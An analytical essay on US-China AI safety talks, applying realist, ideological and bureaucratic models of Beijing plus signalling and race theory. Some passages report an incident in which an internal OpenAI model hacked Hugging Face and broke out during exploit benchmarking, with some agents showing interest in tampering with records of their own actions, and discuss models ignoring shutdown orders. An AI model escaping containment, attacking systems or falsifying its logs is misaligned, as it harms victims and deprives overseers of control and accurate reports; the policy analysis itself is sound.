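
McGuire says Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva meeting to explain the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, remembers it similarly. He told the American broadcaster NPR in *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese officials were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" and did not take the risks seriously.

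Both men worked for the American side, and no Chinese participant has given an account as frank. The behavior they describe also has more than one explanation. McGuire notes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called US export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. Officials who believed this would bring it up at any meeting about AI, even one where they also hoped to learn something.

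The United States also seeks advantage in these talks. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argued in July 2026 that a dialogue would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If American officials can gather intelligence at a meeting and still take its subject seriously, Chinese officials presumably can too.

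The agenda has also changed since Geneva. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese labs might learn something useful from that, but it would not get them any chips. However, the AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, where Chinese negotiators can ask for chips in the next session. McGuire's premise fits 2024 well, but it is too early to say whether it fits the new round.

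### Does only the balance of power matter?

McGuire names three things that could change Beijing's position. Washington could loosen its controls and let China catch up. It could widen its lead, which he recommends under the name "maximum pressure". Or both governments could wait for a disaster that shocks China's leaders into cooperating. Bessent agrees that the lead matters. According to Domino Theory, he told CNBC in May that he doubted the talks would look the same if China had such a lead.

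The third possibility is a problem for the argument. A disaster would influence China's leaders by convincing them that the danger was real, without giving China more chips or changing the gap between the two countries' models. So McGuire already accepts that a change of belief can move Beijing while the balance of power stays the same. The remaining dispute is whether anything short of a disaster can change those beliefs. Realism does not settle this, because a government that weighs gains against dangers needs a source for its estimate of the dangers.

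Johnston concluded that China's realpolitik came mainly from ideas and much less from the structure of international politics. Ideas can change, but the habits of thought he traced had lasted for centuries, so negotiators have little reason to expect that a dialogue held every few months will change them.

### An illustrative calculation

A small model can show where evidence would influence a government that calculates power. Its numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between them matter.

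Suppose Beijing is deciding whether to require a safeguard, such as a test that every frontier model must pass before release. Skipping the safeguard gains China an amount G, in speed and market share. But skipping it also adds a probability p of a disaster that would cost China L. If China alone adopts the safeguard, a share s of that added risk disappears. The rest remains because it comes from abroad, chiefly from American labs. China should adopt the safeguard when

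p × s × L > G

or, put differently, when p is greater than G ÷ (s × L).

Let G be 10 and L be 500. If the whole risk comes from China's own models, s is 1 and Beijing should act once p passes 2 percent. If only 30 percent of the risk comes from them, s is 0.3 and p has to pass about 6.7 percent. Beijing would give up far more with a general slowdown than with a test, so the last two rows of the table set G at 40.

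| Decision (L = 500 throughout) | G | s | Beijing acts if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard against a danger from China's own models | 10 | 1 | 2% |
| Safeguard against a danger that comes mostly from American models | 10 | 0.3 | 6.7% |
| General slowdown that the United States will match | 40 | 1 | 8% |
| General slowdown by China alone | 40 | 0.3 | 26.7% |

Foreign experts can try to change p, Beijing's estimate of the chance of disaster, by showing Chinese officials what a model did in a test. They would be most likely to succeed with a danger that Chinese models pose to China itself, such as a model that helps criminals break into Chinese banks. A fairly small change in belief would be enough for Beijing to act in that case. To persuade China to slow down alone, they would have to convince Beijing that the chance of disaster was more than one in four.

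Negotiators can also change s, but only through a conditional offer. Say p is 4 percent and s is 0.3. Adopting the safeguard is then worth 6 to China (0.04 × 0.3 × 500), less than the 10 it would give up, so it declines. If Washington promises to adopt the same safeguard only if Beijing does, Beijing's decision removes the whole risk and is worth 20. But if Washington is going to adopt it anyway, Beijing's decision is worth only 6, and Beijing is better off skipping the safeguard and benefiting from American caution. Seth Center raised a similar concern with NPR, saying that Beijing may see an American slowdown as a window of opportunity and keep pushing its commercial models around the world in the meantime.

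Talks have much less effect on G, which consists mostly of what China stands to win in the competition. G may even grow as the gap between Chinese and American models narrows. According to Domino Theory, Anthropic has argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic uses this to argue for tighter export controls, which would also hold back its competitors. A slowdown that both sides could verify would reduce G, because neither would lose ground to the other, but it would require a binding agreement. Talks alone can reduce only the engineering part of G. If American testers showed Chinese testers a cheaper way to run the same test and G fell from 10 to 5, the first threshold in the table would drop from 2 percent to 1 percent.

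L depends on whose losses count. In *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics* (2016), Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, describes China's strategic culture as thoroughly realist, but suggests that outsiders might use the party's own interests to counter its pursuit of national power. A disaster that the country could survive might still bring down its rulers. If they valued that loss at 2,000 instead of 500, the threshold for a danger that comes mostly from American models would fall from 6.7 percent to about 1.7 percent.

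Beijing's actions so far fit the model reasonably well. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) points out that the government published Chen's warning even as it dismissed American calls to slow down. But the bureaucratic model explains the warning too, and the calculation treats Beijing as a single decision-maker, when the ministries that a safeguard would burden are often not the ones that worry about the disaster.

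### Self-interest without trust

Some supporters of talks accept most of the realist picture. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says that each country will make the decisions that matter internally, through the "cold calculus" of national and political self-interest. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does.

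Under this plan, talks would make each side better at safety. For example, the two sides could share ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators' control. Sharing a test could also teach a rival how to build the dangerous ability, so Sheehan would share only what helps safety much more than capability. He would be glad to see even an adversary adopt a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Beijing would lose no power by adopting such a technique, so it would need very little persuading.

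Each side would also benefit from learning what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume that it has none and is racing ahead. Sheehan does not expect Americans to take Chinese assurances on trust, but he thinks a technical discussion soon reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk.

Sheehan agrees with McGuire that the US should not trade chips for safety, in his case because a government that adopts safeguards as a favour to someone else will do it half-heartedly. They disagree about what to expect from a dialogue without a bargain. McGuire seeks limits that Beijing would otherwise refuse, while Sheehan seeks safeguards that Beijing would want anyway if it understood the problem. Sheehan's aim is easier to reach, but he admits that it may not be enough. If the danger calls for both countries to slow down, they will not do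 so by each pursuing its own interest, for the reason given in the last row of the table.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, also starts from self-interest. It argues that the party's core interest is to stay in power, and that a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten that. But its proposal goes further. It wants the two governments to begin discussing how to "pace the frontier", or moderate the speed of AI development. It would build on the first of CCTV's two principles, separating genuine security threats from technological competition. This is a sensible starting point because it sets aside the measures Beijing is most likely to see as attempts to hold it back. However, pacing is the kind of measure for which a government that calculates power would need the most evidence.

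The think tank also suspects that Beijing believes it has its own labs under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. It cites no Chinese source for this, but if it is right, Chinese decision-makers believe s is low. Beijing would then have a strong interest in American safeguards and a much weaker one in its own.

It would also complicate one of the think tank's own proposals, to open the talks with a technical briefing on the July 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, has called that attack the most visceral evidence yet of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The briefing might make Chinese officials more afraid of AI in general, or it might convince them that American companies are careless. Suppose it raised their estimate of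 p from 1.5 to 5 percent but lowered s from 1 to 0.3. The safeguard would still be worth 7.5 to them, less than the 10 it costs, so they would be no more willing to adopt it even though their estimate of p had more than tripled. To avoid that, the Americans would have to show that a Chinese model could do the same thing, and the most convincing way would be for Chinese testers to see one of their own models do it.

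## Does the party's ideology block such evidence or give it weight?

Realism doesn't explain how Beijing arrives at its estimate of the dangers. In the ideological model, the party's doctrine shapes what China's leaders want, fear and believe, and therefore how they interpret a foreign test result. Suppose an American expert shows a Chinese official an AI system that ignores an order to shut down. The official might see a reason for caution, proof that American companies are careless, or an attempt to frighten China out of the AI race. Doctrine could influence which of these interpretations comes to mind first.

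### Xi's Marxist nationalism

Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, wrote the best-known account of Xi's beliefs, *The World According to Xi Jinping* (2022). He calls these beliefs "Marxist nationalism", meaning that Xi has tightened party discipline in politics, increased the state's role in the economy and made foreign policy more assertive. Rudd's central claim is that under Xi "ideology drives policy more often than the other way around".

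Rudd traces Xi's thinking to two Marxist ideas. Historical materialism is the idea that societies advance through class struggle towards socialism, which lets Xi present China's rise and the decline of capitalist countries as one process. Dialectical materialism is the idea that change comes when opposed forces collide, so a leader who believes this looks for the opposing force in every situation. According to Rudd, Xi sees such forces in an arrogant private sector and religious movements at home, and in the United States and its allies abroad. In a 2013 speech that later leaked, Xi told party leaders that the West's final aim was to overthrow the party, and that a regime's collapse "often starts from the ideological area".

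Rudd thinks this habit of mind can produce serious mistakes. In the 1950s Mao believed that the United States was bound to attack China to put down its revolution. No attack came, and Rudd suggests that relations might have begun to thaw a decade earlier without this belief. Officials could treat an American warning about AI with similar suspicion. Those who are already convinced that Washington must oppose China's rise will ask about the motive for the warning before they ask whether it is true.

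Rudd's label is open to dispute. Classical Marxists saw nationalism as a distraction from class struggle, and Deng Xiaoping and his successors never gave up the party's monopoly on power, so Xi may have broken with his predecessors less sharply than Rudd suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, Liu and Tan (2026), political scientists at Wuhan University, agree that ideas matter more than material power in China's AI policy, but they emphasize the much older tradition of the sage-king, a wise ruler who leads the people to an ideal society. They argue that this tradition makes strong state direction of technology seem legitimate. A leadership that draws its authority from guiding technological progress, whether in the Marxist or the sage-king tradition, has some reason to resist warnings that this progress is dangerous.

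### Technology and the rank of nations

Marxists use "productive forces" for the labour, tools and knowledge with which a society produces things. Xi told the Politburo in January 2024 that these forces are "the final cause of all social and political changes", and that the relations of production, meaning institutions and ownership, have to keep up with them (Xi, 2024, *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority*). Read literally, this doctrine is awkward for anyone who wants to slow AI down, because institutions are supposed to adapt to technology and remove whatever obstructs it.

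Chinese leaders' view of history makes the doctrine more urgent. Greer (2024), in *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science*, finds that they expect technology to advance in sudden leaps, with most of the wealth and power going to the countries that leap first. Britain and the United States rose this way, and the leaders think another leap is beginning now. In a 2016 speech that Greer quotes, Xi said that China had "missed technological revolution time and again" and had sunk from a world power to a semi-colonial country that others bullied. Researchers at the think tank CICIR wrote a book on why great powers rise that puts technology ahead of both military strategy and diplomacy. CICIR also drew on the International AI Safety Report, so an institution can believe in the power of technology and still study its dangers.

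Isegoria's *China will be the greatest scientific power the world has ever seen* (2026) quotes an essay in which Greer says that leading this revolution has become the aim of the whole Chinese system. But the revolution he describes is wider than AI. In 2024 he noted that Xi's speeches included AI in a long list of fields, such as materials science, plant breeding and green energy, without favouring any of them. The party could in principle hold back AI and stay committed to the revolution as a whole, though that gets harder as more of the other fields come to depend on AI.

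The party teaches its officials that technology carries risks. In 2022 the office of its national security commission published a study guide for them. *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), the Center for Strategic Translation's English version of part of the guide, says that technological strength decides "the future and destiny of nations" and that backwardness is one reason foreigners were once able to beat China. It also says that many technologies are "double-edged swords" and that China needs an early-warning system for technological risks, with AI first in the list of fields to watch.

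### A very broad idea of security

Xi's "comprehensive national security" concept, introduced in April 2014, treats the economy, culture, technology, the environment and much else as security matters alongside military defence. *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, describes Chinese security as "grounded in political security" and says the party's leadership must remain intact. A danger to the party's rule therefore counts as a danger to the nation. Chen Xiangyang, who directs a research centre on the concept funded by the state security ministry, argues in *What Is the Deeper Significance of the Phrase* that regime security has never been so central to the party's long-term planning. He has a professional interest in saying so, but the white paper also gives political security a central place.

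The white paper acknowledges that AI and other new technologies have brought "a host of unpredictable risks and challenges". It also accuses anti-China forces in the West of trying to "encircle, pressurize and undermine China". An American warning about AI therefore concerns a recognised risk but comes from a suspected enemy.

The Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm* explains that party authorities have long described even friendly offers to join the international order as hostile schemes to weaken the party's rule. Mao called this danger "peaceful evolution", and the Soviet collapse convinced later leaders that it was real. Even a well-meant American offer to help with safety testing could therefore look to the party like another attempt to infiltrate the system.

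### What the party is likely to hear

Ideology could block a warning in several ways. Officials may treat it as a form of containment. In September 2026 Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, described a recent op-ed in Chinese state media whose author accused Washington of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Officials don't need Marxism to suspect this, because Washington is restricting China's access to chips, but doctrine can extend that suspicion to scientists and companies that have nothing to do with export controls. Officials may also find it hard to call a technology dangerous when their leader calls it the engine of history. And admitting that a Chinese model is out of control might look like admitting that the party is not in control.

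The same doctrine could make a warning more powerful. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that the party under Xi had the most catastrophic "worst-case scenario planning mentality" of any regime he could think of. Leaders who plan like this should need less proof than most before they prepare for a disaster. Xi asked the 2022 Party Congress to be ready for worst-case scenarios, but in the same passage he warned that foreign attempts to "suppress and contain China" could escalate at any time. So officials may well prepare for a Chinese model that goes wrong, but they will probably spend more effort preparing for an American model used against them.

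The party also dislikes any power it does not control. Gewirtz pointed to its campaign against the big internet companies, which was meant to limit financial and social risks as well as political ones, and he expects AI companies to be treated similarly eventually. An AI system that ignores its operators would be under nobody's control, not even a company's, so party leaders might fear it more than a realist would predict.

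Beijing has already given up some AI capability for the sake of control. Gewirtz noted that Chinese regulators were forbidding labs to buy Nvidia chips they wanted, because the purchases would give Washington leverage. A realist can also explain this as accepting a short-term loss to avoid a worse dependence. Either way, Beijing sometimes holds back its AI companies when it believes in a danger, though the danger in this case was the United States.

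A theory that predicts party officials will sometimes ignore warnings and sometimes be alarmed by them could explain almost anything unless it specifies when to expect each response. The texts suggest that officials would be receptive when a warning is about losing control of something inside China and the remedy is more supervision by the party. They would resist when the remedy is to slow down or let foreigners inspect, or when accepting the warning would mean that China had learned its lesson from a rival. If so, the same finding would carry more weight in a report from Shanghai AI Lab than in a briefing by the US Treasury.

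### Why has China worried less about terrorists?

In the same ChinaTalk conversation, Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan disagreed about a gap in Chinese thinking on AI risk. To make the risks vivid, Americans often describe terrorists building biological weapons, but Chinese experts have been more sceptical of that scenario. Sheehan's explanation, which he called a "half-baked take", was that Americans, unlike the Chinese, see their country as the first target for terrorists from all over the world. When Beijing talks about terrorism, he said, it mostly means people inside China from one ethnic group.

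Gewirtz called this a bad take, because the party feels profoundly under siege. He thought Chinese officials had worried less because they assumed AI added little to what attackers could already do, and that this assumption might be changing. Sheehan accepted the siege mentality but replied that the party usually sees the United States, not a terrorist group, as the besieger.

The two explanations call for different evidence in the talks. If Gewirtz is right, Chinese officials are mistaken about what models can do, and a good test could correct them. Testers could give novices a dangerous laboratory task, let half of them use a model, and compare the results. If Sheehan is right, Chinese officials might accept the result and remain unconcerned, because they do not expect anyone to use such a model against China. The Americans would need evidence about attackers, such as the criminal gangs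 that run online scam centres in Southeast Asia.

Gewirtz suggested testing the explanations against Japan, which has suffered a sarin gas attack. If experience of terrorism drives the fear, the Japanese should worry more than others about AI and chemical weapons, but nobody in the conversation knew whether they do. Jordan Schneider, the host, said that people in China cannot freely discuss terrorism or organised crime in public, so their silence reveals little about what officials say in private.

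The 2025 white paper fits either view. In its survey of the world, the government calls terrorism a severe threat and, a few lines later, says that AI brings unpredictable risks, but it does not connect the two there. The essays on terrorists and AI that Tsinghua University published in March 2026 slightly support Gewirtz's view, because they suggest that Chinese experts can change their minds about the danger even if the number of terrorists threatening China stays the same.

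### What does "controllable" mean?

In July 2026, according to Kimmel, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". American safety researchers would gladly sign up to that. But the Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, has a political history, and Chinese officials and writers use the idea of control in at least four ways:

- Independence from foreigners. In his 2024 speech, Xi wanted an industrial system that was "self-developed, controllable, secure, and reliable". A Chinese chip is controllable in this sense and an American one is not, however safe the model that runs on it.
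- Political control of content. ASPI's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) describes rules that require AI-generated content to "reflect core socialist values". Researchers at Fudan University even built a test of ideological correctness, on which ByteDance's Doubao-Pro came first. A chatbot that praised a banned movement would be out of control in this sense, even if it obeyed its user perfectly.
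- Management of risk in general. In the 2022 study guide, officials must keep the risks of scientific work "controllable", and the guide's concerns range from gene editing to drones.
- Human control over an AI system. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab wrote on the internet regulator's website that the goal of China's safety framework had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, as China Daily reported in 2025. Wang also mentioned the long-term survival of humanity.

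Only the last of these is close to what American researchers mean by preventing loss of control. The study guide contains both the first and the third in one chapter, so even an official who had studied it carefully could be unsure which one a new instruction referred to.

"Secure" is equally ambiguous. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The official translation of the 2025 white paper uses both English words for it in a single sentence, "safety" for the people and "security" for politics. There is a related problem in Washington, where officials use "security" to justify both model testing and chip controls.

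A joint statement that AI should be secure and controllable could therefore satisfy both sides without committing either to anything. Beijing could replace Nvidia chips with Huawei's, tighten censorship, and claim to have honoured it. Kimmel warns that an agreement has little value if the two countries define its terms differently. Negotiators could reduce the problem by replacing such terms with a measurement, such as how often a model keeps working after its operator orders it to stop. A Chinese official might still care more about the other meanings, but both sides would know what they had agreed to measure.

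### Does doctrine drive decisions or justify them?

Party texts alone cannot show whether leaders believe the doctrine or merely use it, because both kinds of leader will publish the same words. Papadopoulou (2025), in *Geopolitics*, reads two of China's main technology plans, Made in China 2025 and the 2017 AI plan, and concludes that ideology is an active tool that the party uses both to exercise power and to justify it. That is plausible, but the plans do not show which of these two uses comes first. Other scholars lean towards justification. Liu and Tan report Jinghan Zeng's argument that Beijing describes AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

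Zero-Covid is a better test because the party's stated line conflicted with its practical interests. Under this policy, China tried to stamp out every outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) reconstructs what happened from official statements. On 5 May 2022, during Shanghai's two-month lockdown, Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee that "the party's nature and fundamental principles", in Pei's paraphrase, determined the policy. He called for a struggle against anyone who questioned it. In July the Politburo said that officials should count the policy's costs in political terms. On 22 November the government was still promising that nothing would change. Protests broke out across the country four days later. By 8 December the policy was over, and official announcements stopped using the phrase "zero-Covid".

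If doctrine had determined the policy, the party could hardly have dropped it seven months later. Pei gives most weight to the economic cost and the growing evidence that lockdowns could not stop the Omicron variant. Manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row, and local governments were running short of money. Xi had also secured his third term at the October congress, so he risked less by changing course. Pei thinks the protests mainly affected the timing. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Central Party School newspaper, gave the protests a larger role.

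The reversal also has a bureaucratic explanation. According to *The Collapse of Zero-COVID*, local officials took Beijing's first cautious steps to mean that the policy would end quickly, and hurried to reopen so as not to fall behind others. Beijing then accepted what had already happened. The reversal counts against Rudd's version of the ideological model. In an essay published just before it, he expected Xi to muddle through the economic slowdown with as few ideological adjustments as possible. But he also wrote that Xi mixed ideology with pragmatism, and his claim that ideology drives policy "more often than the other way around" allows for exceptions.

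Doctrine still did a good deal of damage. Beijing could have drawn on the experience of Australia and New Zealand, which had abandoned zero-Covid in 2021, and on the advice of Chinese doctors, who had urged the government to prepare. But Pei argues that once Xi had tied the policy to the nature of the party, local officials who stocked up on fever medicine or added hospital beds risked looking disloyal. The country reopened largely unprepared. Academic models that Pei cites estimate between 1 and 1.5 million deaths in the following two months.

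Even after the reversal, the government refused to approve the more advanced Western vaccines, which Pei attributes to concern for its image. Officials also looked for "foreign forces" behind the protests, although Patricia Thornton finds it unlikely that outsiders drove them. The party changed its policy but remained suspicious of foreigners, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to bring it foreign evidence about AI.

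China's AI policy has also swung between control and growth while Xi's security concept stayed in force. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces these swings back to 2017. The concept therefore cannot explain why the rules tightened in one year and loosened in another.

These cases suggest that doctrine has more effect on what officials dare to say and whom they suspect than on the party's final choices, which can change quickly once the damage mounts. If so, Xi's public line on AI is important. He has not tied rapid AI development to the nature of the party in the way he did with zero-Covid, and official texts already list AI among the dangers to watch. A Chinese scientist who warns about loss of control can therefore quote the party's own words for protection. That protection could disappear if Beijing decided that such warnings were part of an American campaign.

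Zero-Covid is an imperfect guide because ending it gave Xi economic growth, while restraining frontier AI would mean giving up growth to avoid a disaster that had not happened yet. There might also be no months of mounting harm to change his mind first.

### What each model predicts

The three models often lead to the same forecast. All of them can explain why Beijing would react to Mythos by building a similar AI model, so that reaction would not help anyone choose between them. Their forecasts differ more on whether Beijing would accept limits. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating controls while it is behind, and sees this as the stronger parallel for AI. That is a realist prediction, and it depends on the size of the gap. In the ideological model, it also matters who seems to have proposed the limit. If Beijing rejected a safeguard that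 Washington had proposed and later adopted the same one under a Chinese name, with the gap unchanged, that would support the ideological model. In the bureaucratic model, the result depends on which agency would bear the burden of the limit.

| | Realist model | Ideological model | Bureaucratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who Beijing sends to talks | Negotiators who can press for chips, and experts who can learn about American models | Trusted party figures with orders to defend the official line, and few scientists who can speak freely | Whichever ministry already deals with the American lead, plus a seat for each agency with a stake |
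| Response to a frightening foreign model | Build an equivalent and strengthen cyber defences | Warn of hostile forces, demand self-reliance and tighten party supervision | Mixed reactions, with each agency proposing a remedy that enlarges its own role |
| Rules at home | Safeguards that cost little in the race or protect against foreign attack | Strict rules on content and on anything that might escape the party's control, even at some cost to growth | Strict drafts that companies and economic planners then soften |
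| Willingness to accept limits | Yes, if they bind the United States at least as tightly and China can check | No, if foreigners seem to impose or inspect them; possibly, if the party can present them as its own | Easy agreement on vague wording, then delay wherever a powerful agency would bear the cost |

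## When can a government believe a rival's warning?

Suppose an American official tells a Chinese counterpart that a new kind of AI model is dangerous and that China should slow down. The United States would gain from a Chinese slowdown whether or not the warning is true, and the Chinese official knows this. Economists and political scientists have worked out when a listener can learn anything from a speaker who has an interest in what the listener decides. Their results apply to Beijing whether the realist, ideological or bureaucratic model describes it best.

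### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that has no direct consequences for the sender and that the receiver cannot check. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. They all say they are good, so the firm learns nothing. If the speaker and listener want exactly the same thing, the listener can believe the speaker. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) uses the example of a bomb disposal squad. Governments discussing AI share some interests but not all.

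*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information gets through in such cases. In its standard example, the sender knows a number m between 0 and 1, which here can stand for how dangerous a type of model is. The receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the sender's message, it chooses an action, such as how much caution to impose. The receiver wants the action to equal m, while the sender wants it to equal m + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it wanted.

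With any bias above zero, the sender cannot simply report m. Say b is 0.05 and the true danger is 0.50. If Beijing took American figures at face value, the Americans would report 0.55. Beijing would learn to subtract 0.05, the Americans would add more, and exact figures would stop meaning anything. Rough categories can survive, because jumping to the next category would be too large an exaggeration even for the sender. The sender can use N distinct messages only if

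2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b is 1/20, the value is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four. It must be below 1, so the sender can convey at most three levels of warning. When b is 1/4, the value is exactly 1 for two messages, so the sender can't convey even two levels.

| Bias b | Levels of warning | Danger that each level covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0 to 0.30, 0.30 to 1 |
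| 1/4 or more | None | Any message could mean anything from 0 to 1 |

The levels get wider towards the top, where exaggeration is most tempting. In the first row, "low" is fairly precise, but "high" covers more than half the scale. An American who told Chinese officials that a feared danger had turned out to be small would therefore give them more exact information than one who warned that the danger was large.

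The formula sets an upper limit on what talk can convey. Dean points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose words carefully. Two governments that have stopped listening to each other can remain in that equilibrium even when their interests are close.

Nobody can measure b for a real government, but it depends on the request. The United States gains little in the AI race if Chinese banks fix a software flaw on American advice, and a lot if Chinese labs delay their best models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes that if Washington reviewed American labs' strongest models before release, those labs would slow down and Chinese ones would catch up, so Washington would want China to adopt similar reviews. An American official could then sincerely believe a warning and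 still have a reason to overstate it.

### Evidence that Beijing can check

One way to make a warning believable is to back it with verifiable evidence, meaning information that the receiver can check or reproduce for itself. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model of such evidence in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in both models, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. For example, if sellers can prove the quality of their goods, the seller with the best goods will do so. Buyers then assume that anyone who stays silent has something worse, so the seller with the second-best goods also has a reason to prove their quality, and so on until a sceptical buyer has learned the quality of nearly all the goods.

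By this logic, if American officials mention alarming test results but show none, Beijing should assume that the results were not very alarming. But the argument works only if Beijing knows that the Americans have the evidence and are free to show it. The Americans might keep a result secret because it would teach people how to attack a power grid. Beijing then could not tell whether the undisclosed evidence was weak or very strong.

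Senders can also choose which results to show. A lab that ran 20 tests could present only the one its model failed, so Chinese officials would want to see all 20 results or, better, choose the tests themselves. A test can prove that a model broke out of its enclosure, but not that China ought to slow down. That recommendation is still cheap talk, with the same bias as before, so American experts might do better to present only the finding.

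### Warnings with a price

A costly signal is an action that requires a sacrifice an insincere sender would not make. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspect that people share most information through ordinary talk rather than costly signals. But rivals have more reason than most to ask for proof of sincerity.

James Fearon's 1997 article on signalling in foreign policy describes two ways a government can make its signals credible. It can sink costs, spending something now that it can't recover, as when it mobilises troops, or it can tie its hands with a public promise that it would suffer for breaking later. Andrew Kydd applied the idea to reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). A trustworthy state can make a concession that is too large for an untrustworthy state to risk, but small enough that the trustworthy state would survive if the other side took advantage of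 it. Mikhail Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet forces in Europe are the usual example.

If Beijing suspects that the Americans want a longer lead in AI, they can best convince it otherwise by giving up some of that lead. Giving up money may not persuade it. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and asks China to delay a model by three months. An insincere American government hopes for an eleven-month lead. But if it first delays its own best model by three months, its lead shrinks to five, and a matching Chinese delay only brings it back to eight. A government that cared only about the lead would therefore have no reason to go first, while one that feared the danger would gain from both delays. It would still risk China not following, which is why Kydd's first step has to be small.

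Making a sacrifice over one issue does not prove sincerity about another. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove its models' safety guardrails to allow unrestricted military use. The company refused to enable domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump barred it from federal contracts. Despite this heavy sacrifice, ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found mostly irony on Chinese social media. On the day of the Pentagon's demand, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese outlet 36Kr called the accusation a lobbying document. Anthropic's defiance of the Pentagon gave Chinese readers no reason to think it meant well by China.

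### Sorting the evidence about AI

| Evidence | What kind it is | What Beijing still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| A published test method | Verifiable, because Chinese labs can run it on their own models | Whether the test measures the right danger |
| A result on an open-weight model | Verifiable, because Chinese testers can download the model and repeat the test | Whether stronger, closed models behave the same way |
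| An incident report | Partly verifiable, if victims or outside investigators have their own records | What the company left out |
| A claim about a secret model | Cheap talk | Nearly everything |
| A company holding back its own product | A costly signal, if the delay loses it money or ground | Whether it had another motive, such as publicity or a shortage of chips |

Results on open-weight models are probably the most useful, since Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. A Chinese lab can repeat an American finding on a Chinese model without trusting American researchers or giving them access to its facilities. Shanghai AI Lab already runs its own evaluations.

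Chinese state media covered American reports on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face within three days of their release. On 26 August, the American safety groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation, and OpenAI released its own technical report. Both came with Chinese translations, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. The reports described about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had assigned hacking tasks. METR found that at least a fifth of them showed interest in tampering with the records of what they had done. On 29 August, *Science and Technology Daily*, which China's science ministry publishes, ran an article that drew heavily on the reports. Its language was strong but neutral and technical.

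Chinese readers cannot rerun OpenAI's internal model. But Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, and OpenAI was admitting to an embarrassing failure, which a company has little reason to invent.

### How a true warning can backfire

A developer that demonstrates a dangerous model to Beijing shows it the danger, but also reveals how advanced the developer's own work is. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how such knowledge affects a race. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the winning team's safety level. How much a team minds losing depends on its "enmity", e. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

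In an example with two teams, e is 0.5 and each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. If neither team knows either ability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both abilities, the stronger team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If it chose a higher level, the weaker team would rather cut its own precautions enough to win than let the stronger team win. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger team chooses 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is about 67 percent. Knowing who is ahead therefore makes the race more dangerous on average, and the danger is greatest when the lead is small.

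Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later dropped the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model, teams cut back on safety when they learn they are close, but have less reason to when they learn the gap is wide. Learning more about each other's progress could therefore make the United States and China less careful, since their models are only months apart. Both papers, however, are about knowing who is ahead. Learning that the technology is more dangerous than expected should make the teams more careful. American experts could try to convey the danger without revealing their labs' progress, for example by demonstrating it on an old or open-weight model.

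A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. ExploitGym, for example, is a benchmark made from real software vulnerabilities that measures how well a model can exploit them. A developer who wanted a model to be better at hacking could have it attempt such tasks thousands of times and train it on its successes. Running the test can also be dangerous, since OpenAI's agents broke out while trying to solve ExploitGym's tasks. Anyone who shares a test like this should also share a way to contain the model.

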